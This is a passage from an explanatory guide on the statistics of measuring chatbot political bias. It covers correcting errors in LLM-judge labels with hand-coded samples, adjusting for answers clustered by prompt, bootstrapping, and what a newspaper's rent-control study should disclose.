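If the judge labels 60 percent of all model B's answers favourable, and in the hand-coded sample it labels 60 percent favourable where people label 50 percent, it overestimates by 10 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50 percent. The newspaper does this separately for each model. The judge doesn't have to be accurate for the method to work, but the hand-coded answers have to come from the same population as the rest, and nobody can have used them to train or adjust the judge.

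Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) by Egami, Hinck and colleagues, gives each answer a corrected label instead. A statistical model first learns from some of the hand-coded answers to predict the human label from the machine label and other information. For an answer that people didn't code, the corrected label is this prediction. For one that they did, it is:

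corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection for hand-coding

Suppose the prediction is 1 (favourable) for three similar answers whose true label is 0. The newspaper hand-codes one of them, and each had a one in three chance of being selected. That answer's corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) / (1/3) = −2, and the other two stay at 1. The corrected labels average 0, which is the true average. The researcher then compares the corrected labels of models A and B.

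This method assumes that every answer had a known, non-zero chance of being selected for hand-coding. The chances can differ, so the newspaper could hand-code a larger share of the answers that contain negations. Egami and colleagues also assume that the human labels are correct. If the coders favour rent control, both methods will reproduce their bias.

These methods matter even when the judge is fairly accurate. Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90 percent accurate and found that 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored the labeling errors contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. On a real collection of texts about misinformation, which a language model labeled with 77.6 percent accuracy, such intervals contained the true value 0.6 percent of the time. Adding 100 human labels raised this to 96.2 percent.

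The gain over human labels alone is smaller. For the example with sensitivity 0.9 and specificities of 0.9 and 0.7, the margins of error for the gap between A and B are as follows, assuming 200 independent hand-coded answers per model and unlimited machine labels:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±10.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.5 points |

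The formula is slightly worse than using human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but they also find that it beats human labels alone only in some conditions. Prediction-powered inference does better here, but it can also be worse than human labels alone when the judge is very poor. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine labels less weight when they are less accurate.

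Even ±7.5 points is too wide to detect a small difference between two chatbots. Halving it would take about 800 hand-coded answers per model.

### Uncertainty over prompts and topics

The newspaper has 600 answers from each model but only 200 prompts, and three answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

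design effect = 1 + correlation × (answers per prompt − 1)

If each prompt has three answers and these correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so 600 answers give only as precise an estimate as 300 independent ones. The margin of error for a share near 50 percent is then ±5.7 points instead of ±4.0. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

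A bootstrap can account for both this grouping and the human labels. The newspaper draws 200 prompts at random from its list, allowing repeats, and takes all the answers and human labels for each. It then recalculates the corrected gap between A and B. It repeats the whole process, including the draw, 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. Keeping both models' answers to a prompt together also makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts will lead both models to answer favourably. If the prompts came from 20 original examples, the newspaper should resample those examples instead.

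Other errors affect every answer at once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested judge models on pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 pairs, 95 percent intervals based on one judge and one instruction contained the average result across all judges and instructions only 78 percent of the time. The intervals had worked reasonably well with 100 pairs, but adding pairs narrowed them while leaving them centred on one judge's result. Messing recommends a small pilot study with several judges and instructions to find out which choices matter most.

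The newspaper's results apply only to rent control. A claim about political issues in general would require testing many issues and resampling by issue. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for standard methods at about 50 groups (here, issues), and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate may have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. A study with fewer issues can report each one separately, or use a Bayesian model designed for grouped data, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) suggests.

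Chalkidis reports p = 0.001 for the effect of templates on neutral prompts, but the 18 combinations behind that result cover only six topics. If we counted each topic once, a sign test couldn't give a p-value below 0.03, even if all six topics shifted in the same direction.

### What the report must disclose

A reader should be able to recalculate the index from the published material. For the rent control study, this means publishing:

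- the formula for the index, with any cut-offs and the treatment of neutral answers and refusals
- every prompt, how the newspaper obtained it, and which prompts share a source
- the exact version of each chatbot, the dates, the temperature and any hidden instructions
- every answer in full, including refusals and repeated answers
- the judge's version and instructions, the second tool's version, and how each handled long answers
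- each coder's labels, the coding instructions, and each answer's chance of selection for hand-coding
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, with confidence intervals
- the code for the correction and the bootstrap, including the unit it resamples

Fiedler adds that a report should say whether its figures are raw or corrected, and which sources of uncertainty its intervals include. The most useful format is a table with one row per answer, giving the model, prompt, repeat number, length, machine scores and any human labels. Other researchers could then replace the share of favourable answers with a different index, such as the average tone or the spread, and check whether the ranking of A and B changes.
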